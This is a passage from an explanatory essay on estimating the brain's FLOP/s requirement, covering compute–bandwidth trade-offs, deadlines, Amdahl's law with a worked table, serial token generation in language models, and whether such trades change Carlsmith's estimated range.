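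For a fixed program, FLOP/s and bandwidth can't replace each other. Under the roofline rule, faster links don't help once data arrives fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. A designer who can choose between programs can trade one for the other. For example, a mixture-of-experts model does less arithmetic but more communication, because it sends each token only to the chips that hold the right experts.

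Suppose, for illustration, that performance is proportional to √(F × B), where F is FLOP/s and B is bandwidth. If B stays fixed, 100 times as many FLOP/s gives only 10 times the performance. Carlsmith uses such diminishing returns to question very high FLOP/s estimates. If the brain performed the equivalent of 1e20 FLOP/s with only as much communication as Christiano estimated, evolution could apparently have produced a better brain by using some of the energy and space devoted to computation for communication instead.

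Even if the brain did work that way, a computer with better communication might match it with fewer FLOP/s. In the illustrative formula, 1e20 FLOP/s with 1e11 bytes per second gives the same performance as 1e16 FLOP/s with 1e15 bytes per second.

The size of this saving depends on the formula. If performance were proportional to F^0.8 × B^0.2, the same extra bandwidth would reduce the requirement only from 1e20 to 1e19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives no measured function for human tasks and notes that the best balance varies from task to task. Evolution also faced different constraints than engineers do, so a function fitted to computers might be wrong for brains. Christiano's proposal is more useful as a reason to doubt that the FLOP/s requirement is a single number than as a way to calculate it.

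### Deadlines and steps in sequence

A FLOP/s requirement always includes a deadline. A task that takes 3.6e18 FLOPs needs 1e15 FLOP/s if it is due in an hour, but 6e12 if it is due in a week. Carlsmith's example tasks have deadlines from one hour to one week, so the choice of deadline alone can change the FLOP/s requirement by a factor of 168.

Dividing the work by the time assumes that any number of processors can share it. But some steps need the results of earlier ones. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out the consequence in 1967, now known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of the work has to run in sequence and n processors can share the rest perfectly, then:

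- speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

Take a job that would occupy one chip for 100 hours, with 1% of the work in sequence:

| Chips | Speed-up | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.99 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 1.10 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 1.01 |

The job takes more than an hour no matter how many chips the owner adds. A machine with 10,000 chips has 100 times the peak FLOP/s of the 100-chip version but finishes only about twice as fast. Meeting a one-hour deadline would require faster chips or a program with fewer sequential steps.

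Language models generate text serially because each token depends on the ones before it. At 50 tokens per second, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take 200 seconds. More chips could explore other lines of reasoning at the same time, but would not shorten this one. A small model that reasons at length therefore saves memory but may miss a deadline that a larger model would meet.

The brain probably relies much less on long sequences of steps for quick tasks. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, so someone who recognises a word in half a second has time for only about 100 consecutive neural steps. Most of the work must happen in parallel across a huge number of neurons. A program organised in the same way could use many processors at once, and since a message between neighbouring chips takes about a microsecond, they would have time to exchange results between steps. A program that does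 the same task by a different method might be harder to divide among processors.

### Whether these trades matter

Realistic trades are arguably too small to matter. Carlsmith's mechanistic range runs from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, a factor of 10,000, and he doesn't rule out figures outside it. An 8% saving from a look-up table or a one-third increase from checkpointing is negligible by comparison. The extreme trades don't matter in practice either, because nobody could build the table of every answer or wait for Williams's simulation to finish.

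The reply is convincing for trades that leave the program mostly unchanged, but not for those that change it. For example, running only the chosen experts reduces Kimi K3's arithmetic 27-fold. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive, instead of every millisecond, can reduce synaptic arithmetic 10,000-fold, a factor as large as Carlsmith's entire range, but it makes memory access irregular.

More research on the brain, such as better measurements of firing rates, could narrow the range of FLOP/s for a particular kind of brain model, but the minimum FLOP/s would still depend on the memory, bandwidth and time available.
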